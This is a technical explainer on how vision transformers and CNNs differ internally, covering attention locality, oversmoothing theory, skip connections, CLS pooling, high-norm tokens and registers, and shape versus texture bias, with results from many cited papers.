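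Later recipes train ViTs on ImageNet much more effectively. DeiT, one of the best known, heavily distorts the training images. In a ViT-B trained this way, the lower layers attend mostly locally and the higher ones globally, according to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022). *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet labels with single pixels as tokens, and its early layers concentrated on small groups of pixels even more than those of the ordinary ViT-B. But both models are base-sized, and Raghu and colleagues had already found local heads in a base-sized ViT trained on ImageNet, so these results don't settle whether a large ViT would learn them from ImageNet with a modern recipe. The two models without local heads may have lacked them because they were poorly trained.

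The training objective also affects the order of local and global processing. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViTs trained by six methods. All had many global heads in the first layers and shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6. Models trained on labels, on captions or by comparing views of an image had only global heads in the last layers. MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, kept a mixture of local and global heads in their later layers.

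There is more direct evidence that attention's usefulness in early layers doesn't come from its long reach. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) restricted the attention in a ViT trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Attention within 5-by-5 windows gave a lower test error than attention over the full 8-by-8 grid. It also fitted the training data better, so the restriction didn't work by preventing overfitting. In *Fast Vision Transformers with HiLo Attention*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2022) report that the small version of LITv1, a transformer with no attention in its early stages, reached 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for a Swin of about the same size.

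### Which pixels affect a token

Attention distance describes one layer at a time, while the effective receptive field covers the whole path from the pixels to a chosen unit. To measure it, Raghu and colleagues computed the gradient of the values at the centre position of a layer's grid with respect to every input pixel, which gives how much those values change when the pixel changes slightly. They averaged the gradient's absolute value over all channels and 32 images.

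The ResNet's receptive fields began small and grew gradually. The ViT's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway up. Even so, the patch at the centre had by far the strongest effect on its own token. This dominance was much weaker when Raghu and colleagues measured the attention output before the skip connection added the old token back. The later attention steps therefore collect information from across the image, while the skip connections keep each token most strongly influenced by its own patch. In the ResNet, the receptive fields looked much alike before and after the skip connection.

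A gradient only captures the effect of very small changes. Covering a distant object completely could alter a token more than its gradient suggests.

### Why attention smooths

Each output of an attention head is a weighted average, and averaging makes values more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, and each gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. The new values are

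$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.5, \qquad 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.5.$$

The difference between the two tokens has halved from 2 to 1. If every layer uses the same weights, the difference halves each time and is about 0.002 after ten layers. If the tokens start at 11 and 9 instead, they become 10.5 and 9.5, so the average stays at 10 and only the difference shrinks.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version. Let z hold one channel's value for every token. They split z into a constant part DC[z], which is the average over the tokens, and the remainder HC[z], which they call the high-frequency part. For any attention matrix A produced by a softmax,

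$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^{t}z]\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^{t}z]\rVert}=0.$$

Applying the attention matrix A repeatedly leaves only a constant, so attention is a *low-pass filter*. This happens because softmax weights are positive and each row of A sums to 1. Such a matrix leaves a constant vector unchanged, and repeated multiplication shrinks everything else towards zero. The result holds for any queries and keys, and Wang and colleagues extend it to a sequence of different attention matrices.

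"High-frequency" here covers every difference between tokens, even a slow change in brightness from one side of the image to the other.

The theorem also leaves out most of a real layer. A head multiplies the tokens by a value matrix W<sub>V</sub> as well as averaging them. With n tokens, and α as the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, Wang and colleagues show that one head can multiply the size of the high-frequency part by at most

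$$\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}},$$

where ‖W<sub>V</sub>‖ is the most that W<sub>V</sub> can stretch any vector. For 197 tokens and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7. The bound guarantees shrinkage only if ‖W<sub>V</sub>‖ is below about 0.37, and otherwise a layer may increase the differences between tokens.

### What counteracts the smoothing

With a skip connection, a layer adds the averaged values to the old ones instead of replacing them. Wang and colleagues show that this can stop the differences from vanishing, and that the MLP can help too. But they argue that high frequencies still inevitably weaken relative to the average as depth grows.

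Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, disagree. They analyse a simplified transformer that has skip connections but no MLPs or normalisation, and uses the same attention matrix and weights in every layer. To illustrate with the two-token example, if the value and output weights multiply everything by a number h before the skip connection adds the old values, each layer multiplies the average of the two tokens by 1 + h and their difference by 1 + h/2.

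- If h = 1, the average doubles and the difference grows by a factor of 1.5. Relative to the average, the difference falls by a quarter.
- If h = −0.5, the average halves and the difference falls only to three quarters. Relative to the average, it grows by half.

The learned weights therefore determine whether the layer smooths or sharpens. Dovonon and colleagues prove that without the skip connection, all tokens in their simplified model must converge.

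They also measured how each type of layer changes the ratio of high-frequency to constant content in trained ViTs. Negative numbers mean smoothing.

| Model | Training images | Attention | MLP | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 | −0.073 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.157 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.338 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 | −0.364 |
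| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.811 |

Attention smooths in four of the five models, and MLPs sharpen in four of the five. Both exceptions are large models. Attention has almost no net effect in ViT-L, and the MLPs also smooth in DeiT3-L. Overall, the ImageNet models became smoother with depth, while the small CIFAR-100 model became less smooth. So smoothing is common in trained ViTs, but the theorem doesn't make it unavoidable.

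### The contrast with convolution

A convolution can have negative weights, so it can increase the differences between tokens. If it weights each token by 1.5 and its neighbour by −0.5, the values 1 and −1 become 2 and −2. A convolution can also blur, so what the filters do in practice depends on training.

Park and Kim trained ResNets and ViTs with the same DeiT-style augmentation for 300 passes through the data. They split the feature maps into spatial frequencies, from broad patterns to changes between neighbouring positions. Attention layers almost always reduced the highest frequencies, while the ViT's MLPs and the ResNet's convolutions amplified them. Variation between positions likewise fell after attention and rose after convolutions and MLPs. The ViT's first few attention layers were an exception and amplified high frequencies. This may be connected to the local heads in early layers,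 though Park and Kim didn't measure individual heads here.

They also added random noise to the input images, in one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy from high-frequency noise and the ViT from low-frequency noise.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, filtered ImageNet validation images to keep only their low or only their high frequencies. ViT-B did better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on the low-frequency images and worse than both on the high-frequency ones. All three networks had the same training augmentations, and ViT-B and ResNet-101 were nearly equal on the original images (82.0% and 81.6%), so overall accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference between them. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise found that CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers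 do.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the low-pass theorem may explain this gap, but the link is indirect at best. A grid of 14 by 14 tokens can represent at most seven full cycles of light and dark across the image. Any finer pattern lies within single patches, and each token's 768 numbers encode it. Averaging tokens can blur the location of a fine texture, but it need not remove a texture that is the same across the whole image.

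Training and smaller design changes also affect how well a transformer uses fine detail. When Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B to imitate a CNN, its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly through better use of high frequencies. Swin and two other modified transformers matched ViT-B on low-frequency images and beat it on high-frequency ones. Among augmentations, pasting a piece of one training image into another helped most with low frequencies, while random colour and shape distortions helped most with high ones. A ViT's weakness with fine detail is therefore partly a result of its training, so an auditor should measure it in the model being audited.

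### What the skip connections carry

Raghu and colleagues compared skip connections with the blocks they bypass by dividing the length of the vector on the skip path, z, by the length of the vector the block adds, f(z). This ratio was higher throughout a ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet-50, so each block of the ViT adds less relative to what is already there.

The blocks in the first half of the ViT altered the patch tokens considerably but left the CLS token almost unchanged. In the second half, the CLS token changed rapidly, mostly through the MLPs, while the patch tokens changed little. This order makes sense because the CLS token starts out the same for every image and can gather little information about it until the patch tokens hold useful features.

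Vectors get longer as blocks add to them, so the ratio can rise even when the blocks add as much as before. Raghu and colleagues checked for this by comparing directions as well as lengths, and saw the same switch. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in DINOv2 using directions alone. Its CLS token turned sharply in the last layers. The patch tokens turned less and increasingly moved together, with their late changes confined to about six effective directions.

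Jacobs and colleagues also disturbed tokens slightly at different depths and measured the effect on the final layer. The later they applied the disturbance, the smaller the effect was for patch tokens and the larger it was for the CLS token.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, trained linear probes on the CLS token of ViT-S/16, which has twelve layers. Their accuracy at classifying ImageNet images was 3.0% after the first layer, 45.9% after the ninth and 78.8% after the last. Someone who probes only the CLS token in the lower half of a ViT could wrongly conclude that the network has extracted little information about the image by that point.

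### Training a ViT with one skip connection missing

The norm ratios suggest, but don't prove, that skip connections make a ViT's layers alike. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training several ViTs, each without skip connections in one block. In every CKA heatmap, the layers below that block remained similar to one another, as did the layers above it, but the two groups had little similarity to each other. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. Removing the connections from a middle block also lowered accuracy by 4%.

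A ViT's skip path runs unbroken from the first layer to the last. ResNets have skip connections too, but theirs can't carry everything through unchanged, because the skip path must transform its input wherever the grid shrinks between stages. This probably contributes to the distinct stages in ResNet heatmaps.

Training a ViT without skip connections is notoriously difficult. *Cutting the Skip* presents a way to do it using specially chosen starting weights, without changing the rest of the architecture. It also argues that skip connections disrupt the hierarchical structure of representations, which fits the results of Raghu and colleagues. Models trained this way may have more distinct layers than today's ViTs, so if they become common, researchers may need to inspect each stage separately.

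### Change is uneven with depth

A ViT's representations can be similar across layers overall but still change more at some depths than at others. Jacobs and colleagues compared each token's representation across layers in a range of ViTs and found that the layers form a few consecutive phases, with high similarity within a phase and lower similarity between phases.

To find out whether the layers in a phase also do similar work, researchers built a copy of DINOv2's ViT-B that applies a few blocks repeatedly in place of twelve different ones. They trained the copy to reproduce the original's activations at every layer. A linear probe on the copy reached 81.2% on ImageNet with two distinct blocks and 83.0% with three, compared with 84.5% for the original. The three-block copy did less well at outlining objects, scoring 43.0 against the original's 47.5, so it lost more of the local detail than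 of the overall class. Swapping layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but swapping them between phases ruined the model.

How a ViT is trained affects these phases. In small experiments on CIFAR-100, Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs with *stochastic depth*, which randomly skips layers during training. Skipping layers more often made them more alike and easier to replace with repeated blocks. Two ViTs with the same architecture can therefore differ in how evenly they change from layer to layer.

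Krishna Kumar describes a different kind of unevenness, in how similar the patch tokens of one image are to one another. The account has three phases: a sudden drop in similarity when the model adds position embeddings, a long stretch of little change, and a rise in the last layers. These are the average cosine similarities, on a scale where 1 means that all tokens point the same way:

| Point in the network | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
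|---|---|---|---|
| Before position embeddings | 0.325 | 0.540 | 0.295 |
| After position embeddings | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.059 |
| After the first layer | 0.437 | 0.489 | 0.090 |
| Halfway | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.202 |
| After the last layer | 0.517 | 0.686 | 0.481 |

The first layer raises similarity again in the two smaller models, but all three models show a clear late rise. In ViT-B, similarity stays between 0.21 and 0.26 from the second layer to the ninth, then climbs to 0.69 over the next three. Steady smoothing, as in the two-token example, would have made the tokens more alike at every layer.

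Krishna Kumar prefers a centred version of the measure, which subtracts the image's average token before comparing. This version is hard to interpret. Centred tokens add up to zero, so if all 196 have the same length, their average similarity is always −1/195, or about −0.005. The early layers' values of −0.004 and −0.005 are close to this. Higher values are possible only if the tokens differ in length, and a few very long tokens could produce them. For ViT-B, the centred values never exceed 0.021 and fall slightly at the end, so the late rise doesn't appear in this version.

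The same paper argues that good ViTs bypass the CLS token. It treats attention as a network of links between tokens and calculates the CLS token's share of the attention flowing through that network. In ViT-B, this share falls from 0.502 in the first layer to 0.004 in the last. An equal share among 197 tokens would be 0.005, so by the last layer the CLS token receives about as much attention as an average token. The measure shows how much other tokens take from the CLS token, not how much it takes from them, so patch tokens may stop using it while it is still collecting information for the final classification. The study examined only finished models and didn't test what happens when the CLS token's links change.

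### Does a late grid position still stand for a place?

Raghu and colleagues tested whether a position in a network's final grid still represents its own part of the image. They recorded the vector at one position for many images, then used CKA to compare these vectors with the pixels of the input patch at each location. If the position still represents its own part of the image, the CKA similarity should be highest for the patch at the same location.

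In ViTs with a CLS token, interior positions matched their own image patches best, while edge positions also resembled other edge patches. In the ResNet, a final position was about equally similar to patches over a broad area. Lower ResNet layers were better localised, but still less so than the ViT. The ResNet's coarse grid doesn't explain the difference, because ViT-B/32 also has a 7 by 7 grid and remained well localised in its higher layers.

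Much of the difference comes from how the networks produce their class scores. A ResNet averages all positions before classifying. If x<sub>i</sub> is the vector at position i, N is the number of positions and w holds the classifier's weights for "dog", then apart from a constant the score for "dog" is

$$w\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i\right)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w\cdot x_i.$$

When a network classifies from the average of its final features, every position contributes equally to the class score. Training can then raise the score for "dog" by putting evidence of a dog into any position, including one over the grass. In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, the classifier never receives the final patch tokens, so a loss on the class alone doesn't train them to represent the whole image. Skip connections also keep carrying information from each token's original patch up through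 the layers.

Raghu and colleagues confirmed the effect of averaging by training ViTs with average pooling instead of the CLS token. They kept the same training settings apart from a lower initial learning rate. Localisation in the higher layers became much weaker.

They then trained linear probes to predict the image's class from one position at a time, using ten labelled images per class. These probes did well in the upper layers of ResNet-50 and the average-pooled ViT, and in that ViT's highest layers, one token worked about as well as all of them together. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the ViT with a CLS token. So the late tokens in an average-pooled ViT are largely interchangeable summaries of the whole image, even though they still form a grid.

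However, a well-localised token is not a copy of its patch. Krishna Kumar trained a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch's original embedding from its token in ViT-S. On a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always outputting zero, the decoder's score fell from 0.66 after the first layer to 0.04 after the last. Giving the decoder all the tokens at once didn't help, so the missing detail hadn't moved to other positions in a form that a linear decoder could use. The comparison by Raghu and colleagues shows which patch a token resembles most, but even that resemblance can be weak.

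Sharing weights between the CLS token and the patch tokens may also blur local information. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the normalisation step before attention pushes the two kinds of token apart, even though it applies the same weights to both. They gave each kind its own normalisation weights in a DINOv2-style ViT-L, which added only 0.05% to the parameter count. The average score for outlining objects rose from 64.5 to 65.6 and depth estimates improved, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Separating other early weights as well increased the gain in outlining to over two points and added about 8% to the parameter count.

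How a network pools its output therefore matters as much as whether it is a CNN or a ViT when reading a late grid as a map. In the final grid of a ResNet or an average-pooled ViT, a high "dog" score in one cell may depend on a dog several cells away. In a ViT with a CLS token, a late patch token usually reflects the content at its own location better, apart from the high-norm tokens that some large models develop, but it contains less of the evidence for the class. Any of these networks can be checked directly by changing the image outside the patch beneath a cell and measuring how much the cell's vector changes. If it changes a lot, the cell's score shouldn't count as evidence about that location alone.

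## Why do some transformer patches stop describing their own part of the image?

In many ViTs, a few patch tokens have vectors far longer than the rest and hold little information about their own part of the image. A vector's length is its *norm*, so these are called *high-norm tokens*. They mostly appear in plain background such as sky or a wall.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these patches while investigating DINOv2, Meta's follow-up to DINO. DINOv2 was good at outlining objects and estimating depth. But LOST, a method that uses a ViT's internal features to find objects in unlabelled images, worked badly with DINOv2 even though it had worked well with DINO. When Darcet and colleagues plotted DINOv2's attention maps, they saw isolated bright spots in the background that DINO's maps didn't have.

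### Where the long tokens appear

In the largest DINOv2, a ViT with 40 layers, most patch tokens have a norm between 0 and 100 after the last layer, but 2.37% have norms above 150. These high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them.

Darcet and colleagues also compared each patch with its four neighbours at the network's input, before attention had mixed information between patches. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours, so the network could discard their content and lose little information. These patches were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background.

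### What they lose and what they gain

Linear probes show that high-norm tokens contain less local information than ordinary ones. One probe correctly predicted the grid position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. Probes that reconstructed a patch's pixels also made larger errors on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones (25.2 against 18.4).

The result reversed when Darcet and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the whole image from a single token. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on ImageNet and on two datasets that require telling similar aircraft or cars apart:

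| Token used | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| High-norm patch token | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary patch token | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

The difference between the two kinds of patch token is small on ImageNet but very large on finer distinctions. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained ViTs learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support the claim that these tokens store such information, but they can't show that the network ever retrieves it.

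### Giving the network spare tokens

If the network needs storage, extra tokens that don't belong to any patch could provide it. Darcet and colleagues added such tokens, called *registers*, to the input. Like the CLS token, a register starts from learned values that are the same for every image. The model processes it in every layer and discards it at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

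Training with registers removed the high-norm patch tokens from DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a supervised ViT). A single register was enough to clear DINOv2's attention maps. LOST's success rate on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, though the original DINO still did better, at 61.9%. With OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's attention values, which looked clean even without registers. Other gains were modest, such as a rise from 46.6 to 47.9 in DINOv2's score for outlining objects.

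The registers took over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a classifier using only that register identified 71.1% of aircraft, close to the 73.3% for high-norm tokens in the same model trained without a register. Ordinary patch tokens held about as much local information with the register as without it.

### Storage or a constant?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a different explanation in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They studied *massive activations*, which are single numbers in a token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical number in it. In ViT-L models from CLIP and DINOv2, they found fewer than four per image. These were always in the same few places in the vector, but the patches that had them varied between images. A ViT-L trained with MAE's reconstruction task had none.

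Setting the two largest activations in CLIP's ViT-L to zero lowered its accuracy considerably, but setting them to their average over many images made almost no difference. Accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, not on how they vary from image to image. They act like a *bias*, a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input.

The way attention works explains how one token can supply a constant. Suppose a head gives most of its attention to a token s, which researchers call an *attention sink*. The head's output for token i is

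$$o_i = A_{is}v_s + \sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j,$$

where A<sub>ij</sub> is the attention that token i gives to token j, and v<sub>j</sub> is token j's value vector. If A<sub>is</sub> is close to 1 for every i, all tokens receive nearly the same addition, v<sub>s</sub>. If v<sub>s</sub> is also the same for every image, the addition is a constant.

Sun and colleagues then took DINOv2 models with four registers and replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which erased anything specific to the current image. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest. This is strong evidence that classification doesn't depend on image-specific information in the registers. It doesn't rule out other uses, because they measured only classification, and the CLS token may already hold the same information.

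### Moving the effect with a few neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors to their source. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the norms jump after the MLP in layer 6, and the CLS token starts attending heavily to the affected patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP, which the researchers called *register neurons*, were consistently very active at those patches.

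To move a high-norm token, researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen patch. They could also arrange several in the shape of a heart. Editing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

They used the same edit to move the activations to an extra token that starts as all zeros, called a *test-time register*, which requires no retraining. With DINOv2's ViT-L, this raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP the rate barely changed (30.8% to 30.9%), much as Darcet and colleagues had found. Switching the register neurons off cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs their activations in some token.

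Another experiment gives causal evidence that a high-norm token loses its local content. Writing a different object's name on an object can make CLIP misclassify it, and this attack worked on 50.5% of the test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the attack's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as after covering the writing in the image (7.6%). If the network had copied the text to other tokens first, the attack should have kept working.

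### Which models have them?

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original analysis on more models. They confirmed high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 model and also found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as its much larger "huge" model. DINO and the small and base DINOv2 models had none. Size therefore matters within the DINOv2 family, but across training methods it doesn't determine whether these tokens appear.

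The probe results varied more than the original paper suggested. In this table, each cell gives the accuracy for ordinary tokens first and for high-norm tokens second, in per cent:

| Model | Naming the token's position | Naming the ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5 / 7.6 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
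| DINOv2, small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin, small | 19.4 / 13.4 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

High-norm tokens are better for classification than other patch tokens in all three plain ViTs that clearly have them, but they obviously lose position information only in DINOv2. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, position is hard to read from any token, although high-norm tokens are much worse than the others for reconstructing pixels. Swin and PVT, transformers whose grids shrink in stages, follow neither pattern consistently. PVT's high-norm tokens score perfectly for position, which could happen if they always appear in the same place.

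A weakness of this comparison is that Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, even in the small DINOv2, where those tokens don't form a separate group.

It is harder to tell whether all the affected models need registers, because the researchers could test the remedy only on DINOv2, the only one with published versions both with and without them. Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at every model size. The small model gained 0.5 points despite having no high-norm tokens to remove, so the accuracy gains don't necessarily come from removing such tokens. Cleaner maps and better object discovery are stronger reasons to use registers.

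### Do the tokens carry background and texture?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that high-norm tokens are "texture sinks". They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models and had a vision-language model describe the patches that activated each feature most. Features from registers matched objects and other high-level concepts, while those from high-norm tokens matched background and texture. Deleting the five most active register features changed the network's later patch representations by 48.17%, as measured by cosine similarity, compared with 0.31% for deleting five features from high-norm tokens.

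This evidence is weaker than it looks. The small DINOv2 is one of the models in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true high-norm tokens, and Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of its tokens with the largest norms. The descriptions are also partly circular, because if the selected tokens lie over background, the patches beneath them will show background whatever the tokens contain. Deleting the five *least* active register features had nearly the same effect as deleting the top five (47.05%), so the damage doesn't depend on which concepts the features represent. Varma and colleagues attribute the damage to a general stabilising role of the registers.

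Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether high-norm tokens stay with the same patches. They fed CLIP two crops of the same image, offset by one patch, and compared the shared region. Each patch there had identical pixels in both crops, but the high-norm tokens often appeared in different places. In ViT-L/14, the CLS token's attention to high-norm tokens had to be shifted 4.4 patches on average to match between crops, compared with 1.3 for its attention to other tokens. A patch's texture therefore doesn't determine whether its token has a high norm, although a high-norm token could move from one patch of sky to another without changing the recorded texture.

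Ro and colleagues also sorted sparse-autoencoder features by how much each one moved between the crops. In two of three CLIP models, high-norm tokens mostly activated the unstable features, which they interpret as global. In the third, which takes larger images, high-norm tokens also strongly activated stable features linked to background regions, so one token can carry both kinds of information.

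The evidence better supports the global-information account of what high-norm tokens contain. That evidence comes from classification probes in several models that clearly have such tokens, while the texture account relies mainly on one layer of a model that apparently lacks them.

### Two uses for the same bright spot

A token can contain information about an image without passing it on. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two functions of a sink. The first is to let a head add almost nothing. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something, but if it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is close to zero too. The second is what they call *broadcast*, in which the sink has a value vector of normal length and the head adds this vector to every token.

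Both kinds occur in the largest DINOv2, the first mainly in early and middle layers and the second in deeper ones. Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference by editing the sinks' value vectors. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value barely changed the final patch tokens, while zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. Broadcast sinks therefore send largely the same information for every image, as Sun and colleagues' account predicts.

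This makes the two main accounts compatible. Probes can read information about the whole image from high-norm tokens, but most of what other tokens receive from them is constant.

It's still unclear why training produces such tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) attribute them to "lazy aggregation". They argue that because a label or caption describes the whole image, and attention is global, the network can use background patches as a shortcut to represent the whole image. They address this by selecting which patches feed the CLS token. DINOv3's developers kept registers after comparing them with two alternatives, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). But *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) cites DINOv3 as a sign that registers may not be enough in very large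 training runs.

### Is there a counterpart in CNNs?

Convolution doesn't require a do-nothing sink because its weights don't have to sum to 1, so a filter can output zero when its pattern is absent. Extreme values can still arise for other reasons. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These were concentrated in a few channels and grew gradually from layer to layer. In a small ViT trained on ten ImageNet classes, the massive activations were on the CLS token.

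Fahradyan and colleagues argue that such large activations make a network's output less sensitive to small input changes designed to cause errors. Setting the four largest activations in a tiny ViT to zero lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones had almost no effect. They ran this test on transformers but not on their ResNet. The ResNet also lacked batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel, so results from it may not apply to an ordinary ResNet-50.

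A large channel also differs from a repurposed patch because a channel covers the whole grid. To find a counterpart in a CNN, researchers would need to measure the vector's length at each grid position, check whether the longest vectors lie over plain background, and run the same position, pixel and classification probes. Fahradyan and colleagues didn't do this, so we don't yet know whether CNNs have a counterpart. The ConvNeXt and smaller ViT versions of DINOv3 would be a good pair to compare.

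### Reading a bright spot on a token map

A bright spot on a map of token norms or attention may mark where the network stores information or directs attention it doesn't need, rather than evidence for its answer. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that sharp peaks in the CLS token's attention consistently fall on high-norm tokens, mostly in repetitive regions without meaningful content. The problem can also affect language models that receive the tokens. In a version of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, Jiang and colleagues found that the language model also attended to these background patches. A test-time register removed the spots and left the average benchmark score unchanged at 46.2.

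Checking token norms catches many of these cases but not all. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2's ViT-L at tokens with ordinary norms. An auditor can also shift the crop by one patch, as Ro and colleagues did, and see whether the spot stays with the same content. If a skin-cancer model's map has a bright spot on bare skin beside the lesion, and the spot moves to different content after the shift, the spot shouldn't count as evidence that the model used that skin.

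## Do the two families rely on different visual cues?

A photograph of a cat offers several cues for recognising it: the outline of the body, the shapes of smaller parts such as the ears, the texture of the fur, and the colour. The widespread belief that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture and ViTs mainly by shape comes largely from one test, which later researchers have criticised on several grounds. If the belief were true, an auditor could guess from the architecture alone that a CNN trained on skin lesions responds to a lesion's surface and a ViT to its outline.

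### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested CNNs on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which contain almost no texture. CNNs recognised far fewer of these than people did, but the result was hard to interpret because the networks had not been trained on such images. The combined images look more natural than silhouettes or line drawings. They were made with *style transfer*, an algorithm that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. For this image, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

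The full test has 1,280 such images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. The possible answers are 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, with no hint about whether to go by shape or texture. The score, called *shape bias*, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

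where n<sub>shape</sub> is the number of answers that match the image's shape and n<sub>texture</sub> the number that match its texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so a convolutional network can learn to classify by shape.

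### Replacing convolution with attention

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolution encourages the use of texture. They trained a ResNet-50 and a version with attention in place of every convolutional layer, using the same settings for both. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. However, each attention layer covered a neighbourhood only seven positions wide, so this network was not a ViT. The result suggests that computing weights from the image's content doesn't by itself favour shape, but it provides little evidence about attention across the whole image.

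Changing the preparation of the training images had a much larger effect. Standard training uses random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of the photograph and often cut off most of an object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

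At first, 11.7% of ResNet-50's answers matched the shape and 48.4% matched the texture, so about 40% matched neither. After all the changes, 38.3% matched the shape and 23.3% matched the texture. The network had become better at naming shapes and worse at naming textures. The ratio alone doesn't show that both happened, because either change would have shifted it.

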